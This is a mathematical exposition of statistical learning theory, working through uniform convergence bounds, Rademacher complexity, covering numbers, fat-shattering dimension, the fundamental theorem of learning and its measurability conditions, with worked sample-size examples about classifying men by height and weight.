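In the realizable case, Anthony and Bartlett replace Hoeffding's inequality with a simple count. If a hypothesis fits S perfectly but makes at least εm/2 errors on S′, the coins must have put all those errors in S′, which happens with probability at most 2^(−εm/2). The bound becomes 2 Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2), for m ≥ 8/ε. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, this general bound requires about 880 men for the rectangles, five times as many as the direct proof.

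In the agnostic case, the finite-class bound required 3,879 men for an excess risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence when the edges were whole pounds and inches. The 1971 theorem requires about 167,000 for the same guarantee with arbitrary real edges. Even if each edge is a 64-bit number, the finite-class bound requires only about 36,000, so it is the better bound for rectangles on a computer.

For other finite classes, the 1971 theorem gives the better bound. Anthony and Bartlett consider half-spaces whose n inputs are all 0 or 1. For large n, there are at least 2^((n² − n)/2) different such classifiers, so the finite-class bound grows with n². Their VC dimension is only n + 1, so the VC bound's advantage increases with n. With 1,000 inputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound requires at least 17 million examples, and the VC bound about 8.6 million.

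### Better constants and the missing logarithm

Much of the 28,300-example requirement comes from the constant 1/8 in the exponent. *Distribution-Dependent Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds* lists later versions of the theorem that raise this constant to 1/4, then 1, then 2, which is the constant in Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis. Devroye (1982), in *Bounds for the uniform deviation of empirical measures*, reached 2 by evaluating the growth function at m² points instead of 2m. Using more points increases the required sample size only slightly, because the number of points affects it only through its logarithm. For half-planes, Devroye's bound reduces the requirement to about 2,500 examples.

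Shortcuts in the proof can greatly increase the number of examples required. Garivier (2018), in *VC dimension, Sauer's Lemma, Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, bounds the average of the largest gap and then applies Markov's inequality, which puts 1/δ where ln(1/δ) would suffice. This version proves that finite dimension is sufficient, but it requires about 4.9 million examples for half-planes. Garivier calls the step a "poor idea" in the slides.

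Better constants do not remove another inefficiency. If we solve the 1971 bound for m, the term ln Π(2m) is about d ln(2em/d), and m itself is roughly proportional to 1/ε². The required sample therefore has the order

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

The sharp order of the sample complexity of uniform convergence is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², without ln(1/ε). Garivier and Wu (2019), in *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, state it as both an upper and a lower bound, up to constant factors. For the half-planes, the expression equals about 600, but this does not give a sample size without the constant.

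The logarithm enters at the last step of the proof, where the union bound adds the full failure probability of every labeling. Many labelings of the 2m points differ at only a few points, so their differences in error between S and S′ are almost equal. The union bound still counts them separately, just as it did with two networks that differ slightly in one parameter.

A technique called chaining uses the similarity between hypotheses. With the 2m points fixed, each hypothesis has a pattern of errors, and the distance between two patterns is the fraction of points at which they differ. For each level j, we choose a list of patterns that are more than 2⁻ʲ apart, with every pattern within 2⁻ʲ of one on the list. We can then reach any pattern from a single starting pattern through closer and closer approximations. The difference between the pattern's error rates on S and S′ is the sum of the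 contributions from these moves.

The proof applies a separate union bound at each level. A result of Haussler limits the list at level j to (c·2ʲ)^d patterns, for a constant c, however large m is. From one level to the next, this limit grows by a factor of 2^d. But the moves become half as large, so the random swaps have less effect on them, and large deviations become much less likely. The total over all levels stays under control, and no power of m remains in front of the exponential:

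P( for some h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε ) ≤ c₁ c₂^d exp(−c₃mε²)

Anthony and Bartlett attribute this theorem to Talagrand (1994). The lecture notes *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2023) explain that Haussler's result on its own only replaces a dependence on ln m with one on ln(1/ε), and that chaining then removes the dependence on ln(1/ε).

At ordinary precision, the improvement may not reduce the number of examples required. The proof of the chaining step in Anthony and Bartlett, chosen for simplicity, applies only when m is at least 400(d + 1)/ε². For half-planes with ε = 0.1, that is 160,000 examples, more than five times what the 1971 bound requires. The logarithm also grows slowly. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies 1/ε² by 10,000 and the 1971 requirement by about 18,300, so the logarithm adds a factor of less than two.

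## Real-valued predictors and data-dependent measures of size

A rule that predicts a man's weight from his height returns a number, and the growth function is useless for such rules. Even straight lines give infinitely many different predictions for a single man, so there is no finite list of predictions to apply the union bound to. But most of these predictions are almost the same, so for real-valued predictors the theory replaces counting with measures of size that give little weight to small differences.

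### Matching random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Take a fixed sample of m examples z_i = (x_i, y_i), write ℓ(h, z_i) for the loss of h on z_i, and toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign σ_i of +1 or −1. The complexity of H on S is the best match between losses and signs, averaged over the coin tosses:

Rad(H, S) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/m) Σ σ_i ℓ(h, z_i) ]

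A class with one hypothesis has complexity 0, because its losses are fixed and the signs average to zero. If the losses are 0 or 1 and the class can produce every pattern of them, then for any choice of signs some hypothesis has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, so the complexity is ½.

Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, bounds the expected largest generalization gap with the second sample S′ and the random swaps of the 1971 proof, but without a union bound:

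E sup ( L_D(h) − L_S(h) )

≤ E sup ( L_S′(h) − L_S(h) )

= E sup (1/m) Σ σ_i ( ℓ(h, z′_i) − ℓ(h, z_i) )

≤ 2 E Rad(H, S)

The first inequality holds because L_D(h) is the average of L_S′(h) over all possible second samples, and choosing h after seeing S′ can only enlarge the gap. The random signs represent swaps of examples between S and S′, which leave the expectation unchanged. In the last step, we let one hypothesis maximize the terms from S′ and another maximize the terms from S. Each maximum has expectation E Rad(H, S).

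This bounds the average gap over all samples. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Sutherland uses McDiarmid's inequality. If changing any one of m independent examples changes some quantity by at most c, the quantity exceeds its expectation by more than t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(mc²)). When losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes every L_S(h) by at most 1/m, so the largest gap also changes by at most 1/m. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H therefore satisfies

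L_D(h) − L_S(h) ≤ 2 E Rad(H, S) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.012. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives exactly the same term for a single hypothesis fixed in advance, so the complexity term is the entire increase in the bound from letting the learner choose its hypothesis using the data.

Applying the bound to the loss 1 − ℓ as well gives the two-sided version, as van Erven (2024) shows in *Machine Learning Theory 2024 Lecture 6*. That loss has the same complexity because shifting all the loss vectors by a fixed vector and reversing their signs both leave the complexity unchanged. Van Erven also proves a converse, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest absolute gap is at least ½ E Rad(H, S) − √(2 ln(2/δ)/m). For bounded losses, two-sided uniform convergence under D therefore holds exactly when the expected complexity tends to 0.

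Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution. Suppose H contains every rule that classifies men by height alone. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the VC bound gives no guarantee. But if the men in some population have only three different heights, in equal numbers, then a rule amounts to three yes-or-no choices. For a sample of 1,000 men, the Rademacher complexity is about 0.022, and the expected largest gap between sample error and true error is at most 0.044.

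The learner does not need to know in advance that the population is so simple. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) shows that one sample and one set of coin tosses are enough to estimate the complexity, with an error very unlikely to be much above 1/√m. In classification, however, computing this estimate requires finding the function that best matches the signs given by the coin tosses. This amounts to running ERM on random labels, which is computationally hard for most interesting classes. The paper therefore bounds the complexity of elaborate classes using the simpler classes that make them up. For example, the set of all weighted averages of functions from a class has the same complexity as the class itself.

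### Linear predictors and the missing dimension

For linear predictors, a few lines of algebra give the bound. Let H contain the functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and let every input satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ R. If we put the prediction w·x_i in place of the loss, the complexity is

(1/m) E sup w·(Σ σ_i x_i) ≤ (B/m) E ‖Σ σ_i x_i‖ ≤ (B/m) √(Σ ‖x_i‖²) ≤ BR/√m

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum Σ σ_i x_i is the endpoint of a random walk whose steps have length at most R. The walk's expected squared distance from its start is the sum of the squared step lengths, because the product of the signs σ_i and σ_j averages to zero when i ≠ j. After m steps, the walk is therefore typically within about R√m of its start, whatever the dimension.

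With B = 1, R = 5 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.05, whether x has two coordinates or two million.

The bound can still depend on the dimension if R grows with it. If x has a million coordinates between −1 and 1, its norm can be as large as 1,000, and with B = 1 and 10,000 examples the bound is 10, which is useless. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, give a bound for classes that limit the sum of the absolute weights instead. If this sum is at most B and each of the n coordinates lies between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most B√(2 ln(2n)/m). In the same example, this bound is 0.054. So a learner can use a million inputs if the sum of their absolute weights is small.

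### From predictions to losses

The contraction lemma extends these bounds from predictions to losses, which define the generalization gap. A function is M-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most M times the change in its input. If the loss on each example is an M-Lipschitz function of the prediction, the complexity of the losses is at most M times the complexity of the predictions.

Sutherland's proof handles one example at a time, with M = 1. Let φ be the loss on the first example as a function of the prediction. Averaging over the first sign gives a supremum over two hypotheses, h and h′, in which the first example contributes φ(h(x₁)) − φ(h′(x₁)). This is at most |h(x₁) − h′(x₁)|. Swapping h and h′ leaves the remaining terms unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value without changing the supremum. This gives the original expression with the first example's loss replaced by its prediction.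 Repeating the argument for all m examples proves the lemma.

The absolute loss |h(x) − y| is 1-Lipschitz, and so is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)) with labels y = ±1. The squared loss isn't Lipschitz over the whole line, but it is 4BR-Lipschitz if predictions and targets stay between −BR and BR. For logistic regression with the norm limits above, Sutherland's bound on the excess risk of ERM is

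(BR/√m) ( 2 + √(2 ln(2/δ)) )

With BR = 5, an excess of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 55,600 examples in any number of dimensions.

This is consistent with the VC dimension of n + 1 for half-spaces. Multiplying w by a positive constant leaves every label unchanged, so limiting its norm does not restrict the half-spaces. The 0–1 loss jumps where w·x changes sign, so the lemma does not apply to it. Replacing the jump with a slope of width γ gives a 1/γ-Lipschitz loss. In the resulting bound on the classification error, every training example with y w·x < γ counts as a mistake, and the complexity term is 2BR/(γ√m).

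### Covering numbers and chaining

Another way to ignore small differences is to approximate the class by a finite list. On m given points, a list of functions is an α-cover of H if every hypothesis is within α of some function on the list at all m points. The covering number N(α, m) is the smallest list size that suffices for any m points. For the predictors x ↦ wx with w and x between −1 and 1, the ten predictors with slopes −0.9, −0.7, ..., 0.9 form a 0.1-cover, however many points there are.

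If we take the cover of the losses, and they lie between 0 and 1, a finite-class argument gives

Rad(H, S) ≤ α + √( ln N(α, m) / 2m )

Uniform convergence holds if ln N(α, m)/m tends to 0 for every α > 0. Dudley, Giné and Zinn proved that, for bounded classes, this condition is also necessary for convergence at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.

A single cover can give a loose bound. Thresholds on 1,000 different heights produce 1,001 labelings, and for α below ½ the cover needs a separate function for each, so the second term is 0.059. The actual complexity is about 0.025. Chaining, the technique that removed the logarithm from the VC bound, closes most of this gap by combining covers at scales 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Here it measures the distance between two functions by their root-mean-square difference on the sample, so two thresholds with ten of the 1,000 heights between them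 are only 0.1 apart. Adding up the contributions from all the scales gives a bound of the form

Rad(H, S) ≤ (C/√m) ∫ √( ln N₂(α) ) dα

where N₂ is the covering number for this distance and C is a constant. For thresholds, N₂(α) is of the order 1/α² whatever the sample size, so the integral is finite and the complexity is of order 1/√m. Lecture notes from MIT use the same example to show that a single cover leaves an unnecessary logarithm.

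### Fat-shattering

Covering numbers determine whether uniform convergence holds, but they are harder to work with than a dimension. Kearns and Schapire proposed a dimension for real-valued functions that depends on a scale γ > 0. A class γ-shatters the points x₁, ..., x_d if there are levels s₁, ..., s_d such that, for every way of marking each point "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least s_i + γ at each high point x_i and at most s_i − γ at each low one. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. For functions with values 0 and 1, it equals the VC dimension for every γ up to ½.

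In *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (1997), Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved that a bounded class has distribution-free uniform convergence exactly when this dimension is finite at every scale. Probabilists call such classes uniform Glivenko–Cantelli classes.

To see why finiteness is necessary, suppose a class γ-shatters arbitrarily large sets, and let D be uniform on a shattered set with far more than m points. One function is high on the sampled points and low on the rest, so its sample average tends to be too high. Another is low on the sampled points and high on the rest, so its sample average tends to be too low. The levels s_i may offset one of these errors but not both, so at least one of the two functions has a gap of nearly 2γ. To prove that finiteness is also sufficient, Alon and colleagues round the function values to a finite grid and generalize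 Sauer's lemma. The logarithm of the covering number then grows no faster than ln² m, which is negligible compared with m.

The scale matters even for simple classes. One of their examples is the class of all functions on the positive integers with values between 0 and e^(−x). A point x can belong to a γ-shattered set only if e^(−x) is at least 2γ, so the dimension is 3 at γ = 0.01 and 8 at γ = 0.0001. If shattering did not require the margin γ, the class would shatter sets of every size, even though it has uniform convergence.

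### The exact scale

The 1997 theorem loses a constant factor when the dimension is finite only at coarse scales. Finite dimension at scale γ guarantees that the largest gap eventually falls to some multiple of γ, and the proof allows a multiple as large as 24. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, found the exact relation. They measure scale by the full width θ between high and low values, which is 2γ in the definition above. For every bounded class and every θ > 0, they prove that these conditions are equivalent:

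- For every ε > 0, the largest gap is at most θ + ε with high probability, for a sample size that does not depend on the distribution.
- For every ε > 0, some learning rule gets within θ/2 + ε of the lowest expected absolute error in the class, again with one sample size for all distributions.
- The fat-shattering dimension is finite at every width above θ.

Long had proved in 2001 that the last two are equivalent. The new results are the exact scale for uniform convergence and a smaller sample size for learning, of order d/ε² instead of d/ε³ up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension.

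The class of all functions with values 0.4 and 0.6 shows where the factor of ½ comes from. It shatters sets of any size at width 0.2 and none at a greater width. The gap can never exceed 0.2, and a learner that always predicts 0.5 comes within 0.1 of the best function in the class without looking at the data. The constant 0.5 is outside the class but forms a cover at scale 0.1 by itself, while a cover made only of members needs all 2^m patterns on m points at any scale below 0.2. Earlier proofs lost a factor of two by bounding covers through sets of well-separated members, whereas Aiyer and colleagues construct the cover directly.

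Their construction also answers a question from the 1997 paper, whether ln² m in the covering bound could be reduced to ln m. If θ* is the width above which the dimension becomes finite, the reduction is possible at scales above 2θ*, but some classes require essentially ln² m at scales between θ*/2 and θ*.

### Predicting probabilities

If the tailor sorts men into slight, medium and heavy builds, and sometimes sorts identical men differently, a useful predictor returns a probability for each build. *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (Dhanakshirur and Tewari, 2026) extends the theory to such predictors for any finite number K of labels, assuming that the true conditional probabilities belong to the class. In its version of shattering, two labels are chosen at each point, and predictors in the class must be able to make the difference between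 the two probabilities high or low, with margin γ, in every combination across the points. The class is learnable exactly when the resulting dimension is finite at every scale, or equivalently when the probability of each label is learnable separately. Up to logarithms, (Kd + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for ERM, where d is the dimension at a scale proportional to ε/K.

The theorem requires a bounded loss that the true probabilities minimize on average, such as the Brier score, which is based on squared differences. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, does not qualify because it grows without limit as the predicted probability of the observed label approaches zero. Dhanakshirur and Tewari can cover it only by adding restrictions or modifying the class.

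### Independence and bounded losses

The proof of the Rademacher bound uses the independence of the examples twice, once to swap members of the two samples and once in McDiarmid's inequality. Neither step would be valid for a thousand measurements of the same man, because they are not independent examples.

Bounded losses matter mainly for McDiarmid's inequality, since symmetrization only requires finite expectations. Light tails can often replace a strict bound. Gaussian inputs, for example, have no maximum norm R, so for linear predictors Sutherland replaces R with the square root of E‖x‖² and obtains the same bound on the expected complexity.

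Without any such restriction, uniform convergence can fail completely. Suppose x has a standard normal distribution, y = 3x, and H contains every line x ↦ wx, with no limit on w. Under squared loss,

L_D(h) − L_S(h) = (w − 3)² ( 1 − (1/m) Σ x_i² )

For any sample size, the average of the x_i² is below 1 with probability greater than 1/2. When it is, the gap grows without limit as w moves away from 3, so its supremum is infinite. Yet ERM returns w = 3 whenever some x_i is nonzero, and that predictor has zero risk.

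## When uniform convergence is necessary for learning

Finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence, and uniform convergence makes ERM succeed. In binary classification, a class without uniform convergence is not learnable by any algorithm, provided that one sample size has to work for every distribution. This direction is less obvious because a learner returns only one hypothesis, so it might succeed on samples that are badly misleading about most of the others.

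### The fundamental theorem

For a class H of functions with values 0 and 1, and the loss that counts mistakes, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. H has finite VC dimension.
2. H has the uniform convergence property.
3. Every ERM rule learns H.
4. H is learnable.

Textbooks call this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, prove it as a cycle, in which each condition implies the next and the last implies the first. The 1971 theorem and Sauer's lemma show that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence. The three inequalities for ERM show that uniform convergence implies the third condition. The third implies the fourth because every class has an ERM rule. The empirical risk on m examples can take only m + 1 values, so some hypothesis minimizes it. The remaining step is to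 show that a learnable class has finite VC dimension.

Sridharan (2012), in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, concludes from the equivalence that if any rule learns H, ERM does too, so no other rule is needed to learn H (though another may need fewer examples or less computing time). The same holds for regression with squared loss, with the fat-shattering dimension in place of the VC dimension, but not for some convex problems or for classification with infinitely many labels.

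### Why a shattered set defeats every learner

Suppose H has infinite VC dimension and someone claims that a learning rule A needs only m examples to get within 1/8 of the best risk with 90% confidence. Since its VC dimension is infinite, H shatters some set C of 2m points. Let D be the uniform distribution over C, with each point's label fixed by a fair coin flip before learning starts. Whatever the labels are, some hypothesis in H matches all of them, so the best risk in the class is 0.

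The sample contains at most m of the 2m points in C, so at least half of C is unseen. The labels of the unseen points are independent of the sample, so the learner's prediction at each of them is wrong with probability ½. Its expected risk is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼, even if it labels every sampled point correctly.

This expectation averages over all 2^(2m) labelings as well as over samples. If the average is at least ¼, at least one labeling has an expected risk of at least ¼. Once we fix that labeling, we no longer need the coins, and D is an ordinary distribution on which A does badly. Krapp and Wirth avoid the coins. For each point v outside the sample, they pair the labelings that differ only at v. The learner receives the same sample under both labelings in a pair, so it makes the same prediction at v, which is right for one and wrong for the other.

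Let p be the probability that the risk of A exceeds 1/8. The risk is at most 1, so its expectation is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expectation is at least ¼, p must be at least 1/7, or about 14%, which is more than the 10% that 90% confidence allows. The argument works for every m and every A, so H is not learnable.

The proof holds for any learner A, even one that can return a function outside H, run for as long as it likes, and is given both the set C and the fact that D is uniform on it. A larger shattered set raises the lower bound on expected risk. If C has 100m points, the sample misses at least 99% of them, so the expected risk is at least 49.5%, hardly better than guessing.

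For a class of finite dimension, the same argument gives a lower bound on the sample size. For example, half-spaces with 1,000 inputs have dimension 1,001, so they shatter a set of 1,000 points. With 500 examples, therefore, no learner can guarantee with 90% confidence that its risk is within 1/8 of the best.

In the agnostic case, a learner needs many more examples when ε is small. Suppose the label at each shattered point comes from a coin whose bias towards 0 or 1 is of order ε. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels at each point to find out which label is more common. Wu states the resulting sample complexity of learning, which is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Uniform convergence has a sample complexity of the same order, so requiring a sample that is representative for the whole class increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

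Uniform convergence holds for exactly the classes that are learnable, but in the realizable case learning can take far fewer examples. Hanneke proved that (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to learn in that case, up to a constant. The number needed for uniform convergence still grows as 1/ε², because even when one hypothesis is perfect, the class may contain others with a risk near one half, and their empirical risks on m examples fluctuate by about 1/√m. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 100 times as large as 1/ε.

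### When the sample size may depend on the target

The bad distribution in the proof depends on the sample size m. For a learner who plans to use 1,000 examples, it has 2,000 points. A learner who collected 10,000 examples from that same distribution could memorize them, since the points still missing would make up only about 0.7% of the population on average. So an infinite VC dimension means that no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution. It does not mean that there is some distribution on which learning fails however many examples the learner collects.

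One way to relax the definition is to let the sample size depend on the hypothesis that the learner has to match. A class is nonuniformly learnable if there are a rule A and a function m(ε, δ, h) such that, for every distribution D, every h in H and every sample size of at least m(ε, δ, h),

L_D(A(S)) ≤ L_D(h) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size must still work for every distribution, but complicated hypotheses may require more data than simple ones.

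A polynomial rule calls a man tall when p(height) ≥ 0, where p is a fixed polynomial. The rules of degree at most k have VC dimension k + 1, so the class of all polynomial rules has infinite VC dimension and is not learnable. ERM fails badly on this class. If x₁, x₂, ... are the heights labeled "tall" in the sample, the polynomial −(x − x₁)²(x − x₂)²⋯ is 0 at those heights and negative everywhere else, so ERM can return the lookup rule. But the class is nonuniformly learnable by structural risk minimization, which adds a penalty for higher degrees to the empirical risk.

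A class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. The penalty method learns any such union. For the converse, let H_n contain the hypotheses h for which m(1/8, 1/8, h) is at most n. Every hypothesis belongs to some H_n. If H_n shattered a set of 2n points, the coin argument would give a distribution on which some h in H_n has zero risk, while A, after n examples, has risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The definition allows this with probability at most 1/8. So the VC dimension of H_n is below 2n, and uniform convergence holds within each H_n, though not at a common rate.

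Every countable class is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, since each hypothesis forms such a class by itself. The class of all rules that classify men by height is not such a union. Suppose it were the union of H₁, H₂, ... with finite dimensions d₁, d₂, .... Then we can choose disjoint sets of heights K₁, K₂, ... such that K_n has d_n + 1 members. For each n, no rule in H_n produces every label in some labeling of K_n. A rule that uses such a labeling on every K_n classifies men by height but is in none of the H_n.

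Under the weaker definition, the learner cannot tell in advance how many examples it will need to match the best hypothesis, because it does not know which hypothesis is best.

### When the distribution is known

Another relaxation is to fix the distribution of the inputs and reveal it to the learner, leaving only the labels unknown. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved in 1991 that finite covers then replace finite VC dimension as the condition for learnability. A class is learnable under the known distribution exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a finite list of hypotheses such that every member of the class is within ε of one on the list, where the distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree on a new input.

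The learner can write down such a list before seeing any data, because the distances depend only on the inputs. Suppose that a list of N hypotheses comes within ε/2 of every member of H. The best hypothesis on the list then has a risk at most ε/2 above the best in H. Running ERM on the list alone adds at most another ε/2, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 8 ln(2N/δ) / ε²

This is the finite-class bound, so the proof needs uniform convergence for the list but not for H.

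For the medium-build rectangles, suppose the learner knows the continuous distributions of weight and of height. If the learner divides each range into 40 intervals of equal probability and rounds a rectangle's edges to the nearest dividing lines, the rectangle's answer changes for at most 5% of men. There are about 740,000 rounded rectangles, so about 13,800 men are enough for an excess risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The 1971 theorem, which doesn't use knowledge of the distribution, required about 167,000 men.

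If no finite list works for some ε, the class contains arbitrarily many hypotheses that are all more than ε apart. Any N of them can serve as possible targets. A fixed set of m inputs has at most 2^m labelings, so the learner can return at most 2^m different functions. Each of these is within ε/2 of at most one target. The learner therefore succeeds for at most 2^m of the N targets, however large N is.

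Some classes are not learnable even when the learner knows the distribution exactly. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let rule j answer yes when the j-th binary digit of x is 1. Any two of these rules disagree half the time, so no finite list of rules contains a close approximation to each of them, and the class is not learnable. It is nonuniformly learnable, though, because it is countable. The class of all height rules, by contrast, isn't nonuniformly learnable. But in a population with only three heights it amounts to eight rules, and a learner who knows the three heights needs at most 1,154 examples for the same accuracy and confidence.

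### Learning while the largest gap stays at 1

Under a single distribution, learning can succeed even when uniform convergence fails completely, as in the lookup-rule example. For a version without the weights and heights, let H contain every rule that outputs yes at finitely many points of [0, 1] and no elsewhere. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let the correct answer always be no.

The rule that answers yes only on the sample points has zero true risk but misclassifies every example in the sample, so the largest gap between empirical and true risk is 1 for every sample, however large. Yet the rule that always answers no also has zero true risk, and a learner can return it without looking at the data.

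If the correct answer is always yes instead, the one-sided property fails too, and ERM may return the indicator of the sample, which has a training error of 0 but a risk of 1. ERM still succeeds by the definition of learning, because every hypothesis in H has a risk of 1 and the excess risk is therefore zero.

Vapnik's stricter definition of consistency excludes this kind of success. As Sridharan explains, the definition requires the lowest empirical risk to approach the lowest true risk, even after we discard all hypotheses whose risk is below some threshold. Here the lowest empirical risk is 0 and the lowest true risk is 1, no matter how large the sample is.

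This is consistent with the fundamental theorem. H shatters every finite subset of [0, 1], so its VC dimension is infinite, and a learner that must handle every distribution must handle the uniform distribution on any 2m points in [0, 1]. Krapp and Wirth observe that the lower bound uses only distributions that are uniform on finitely many points, with labels from a member of H. The theorem therefore holds for any family of distributions that includes these. A learner who can rule them out, perhaps because the inputs are known to have a smooth density, may still learn classes of infinite VC dimension.

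### The measurability condition

Wu, like many textbooks, states the fundamental theorem without any condition on H. This statement is incomplete because uniform convergence concerns the probability that the largest gap is at most ε, and this event may not have a probability. The set of samples that are misleading about a single hypothesis is measurable, which means that the distribution assigns it a probability. But when H is uncountable, the set of samples that are misleading about at least one hypothesis is an uncountable union of such sets, and it need not be measurable.

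Blumer and colleagues adapted an example from Durst and Dudley that shows the damage this can do. It assumes the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Under this assumption, the numbers in [0, 1] can be ordered so that only countably many come before each one. In a version of the example, H contains the rule that always answers yes and, for each number a, the rule that answers yes only for a and the numbers before it. The VC dimension is 1, because no rule answers yes for the later of two numbers and no for the earlier.

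Suppose x is uniformly distributed and the correct answer is always yes. ERM may return the rule that answers yes up to and including the last sample point in the unusual order. This rule fits the sample, but it answers yes only on a countable set, which has probability 0, so its risk is 1. ERM can fail this way at every sample size, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

The 1971 proof breaks down where it swaps the two samples. Suppose each sample is a single point, x in the first and x′ in the second. The event that x′ comes after x in the unusual order is not measurable, so it has no probability. For any fixed x, the event would have probability 1, since only countably many numbers come before x. For any fixed x′, it would have probability 0. If the event were measurable, averaging over x and averaging over x′ would have to give the same answer.

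Krapp and Wirth repair the theorem for the agnostic case by requiring each hypothesis to be measurable. They also require two quantities to be measurable for all large enough sample sizes: the largest gap between risk and empirical risk on one sample, and the largest difference between the empirical risks on two samples. The step from finite VC dimension to uniform convergence uses both quantities, while the lower bound needs only measurable hypotheses. They also adjust the definition of learnability, because the set of samples on which a learning rule succeeds may not be measurable. They require this set to contain a measurable set of probability at least 1 − δ.

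Most classes in use meet the condition. A class H meets it if H has a countable subset such that, for every hypothesis in H, some sequence in the subset eventually agrees with the hypothesis at each point. For example, the rectangles with rational edges form such a subset of the class of all rectangles, so the largest gap over the uncountable class equals the largest gap over a countable one. Krapp and Wirth prove that neural networks with a fixed architecture and common activation functions are learnable, under the further assumption that, for each distribution, every subset of an event of probability 0 is also an event. They leave open whether there is a class of finite VC dimension that no rule can learn in their agnostic setting.

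*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that a weaker measurability condition is enough in the realizable case. The proof only requires a probability for the event that some hypothesis has an error rate at least ε/2 higher on the second sample than on the first. This event need not be measurable, as long as it differs from a measurable set only within a set of probability 0. On the real line and similar spaces, this condition holds for every class whose predictions are jointly measurable in the input and a list of real parameters.

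Gupta also constructs a class that meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Let A be a set of real numbers that is the projection of a Borel set in the plane but is not a Borel set. (Borel sets are those built from intervals or rectangles by countable unions and complements.) The class contains the rule that always answers no and, for each a in A, the rule that answers yes only at a. Suppose each sample has one point, the correct answer is always no, and ε = 1. Then the event is that the second point lies in A and differs from the first. This event is not a Borel set, but it has a well-defined probability under every distribution once subsets of probability-zero sets count as events.

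Gupta's paper comes with the *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a library of 354 theorems for the proof checker Lean 4 that includes a computer-checked version of the fundamental theorem. An AI-driven search under human guidance produced the library, which contains no unproved steps. This version of the theorem uses the weaker measurability condition. It expresses uniform convergence through Rademacher complexity, which must fall below any given level at a sample size that works for every distribution. It also adds an equivalent condition, that a bounded number of training examples, with a little extra information, is enough to reconstruct the labels of the whole sample. Littlestone and Warmuth conjectured in 1986 that every class of finite VC dimension has this property, and Moran and Yehudayoff proved it 30 years later.

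## Proofs that use uniform convergence without naming it

Many proofs bound the risk of a learner's output without mentioning uniform convergence, even though they depend on it. A proof is uniform over a family of hypotheses if the event it shows to have probability at least 1 − δ still gives a valid bound when any member of the family replaces the learner's output. The usual signs of such a proof are a union bound, a supremum or the logarithm of a count.

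The family over which a proof is uniform is often smaller than H, as in the direct proof for rectangles, which needed 176 men. When the sample has a man in each of that proof's four strips, every rectangle that contains the sampled men of medium build and lies inside the true rectangle has a risk of at most ε, including the smallest one. The proof is therefore uniform over these rectangles, but not over all rectangles that fit the sample, because one that extends far beyond the true rectangle may contain many men of other builds whom the sample missed.

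### Perfect fits

In the realizable case, the usual proof for a finite class asks how likely it is that a bad hypothesis fits the whole sample. If h has a risk above ε, it is right about one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and about all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). By the union bound,

P( some h in H has L_S(h) = 0 and L_D(h) > ε ) ≤ |H| exp(−εm)

so m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough. For a million hypotheses, a risk of at most 10% and 99% confidence, that is 185 examples. In the agnostic case, the two-sided bound required 3,823 for an excess risk of at most 10%. If the edges of the medium-build rectangle must lie on whole pounds and inches, 187 men are enough for a risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence, almost as few as the direct proof needs.

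The bound holds for any hypothesis in H that fits the sample perfectly, however the learner found it, although textbooks usually present this as an argument about ERM. It is one-sided uniform convergence restricted to such hypotheses. The restriction replaces 1/ε² with 1/ε, because a hypothesis with a risk of 10% almost never gets 185 examples right in a row.

For infinite classes, computational geometry has the same result under another name. The error region of a hypothesis h is the set of inputs on which h disagrees with the true concept. A set of points is an ε-net if it contains a point from every error region of probability at least ε. When the sample is an ε-net, every hypothesis with a risk of at least ε gets some example wrong, so every hypothesis that fits the sample perfectly has a risk below ε.

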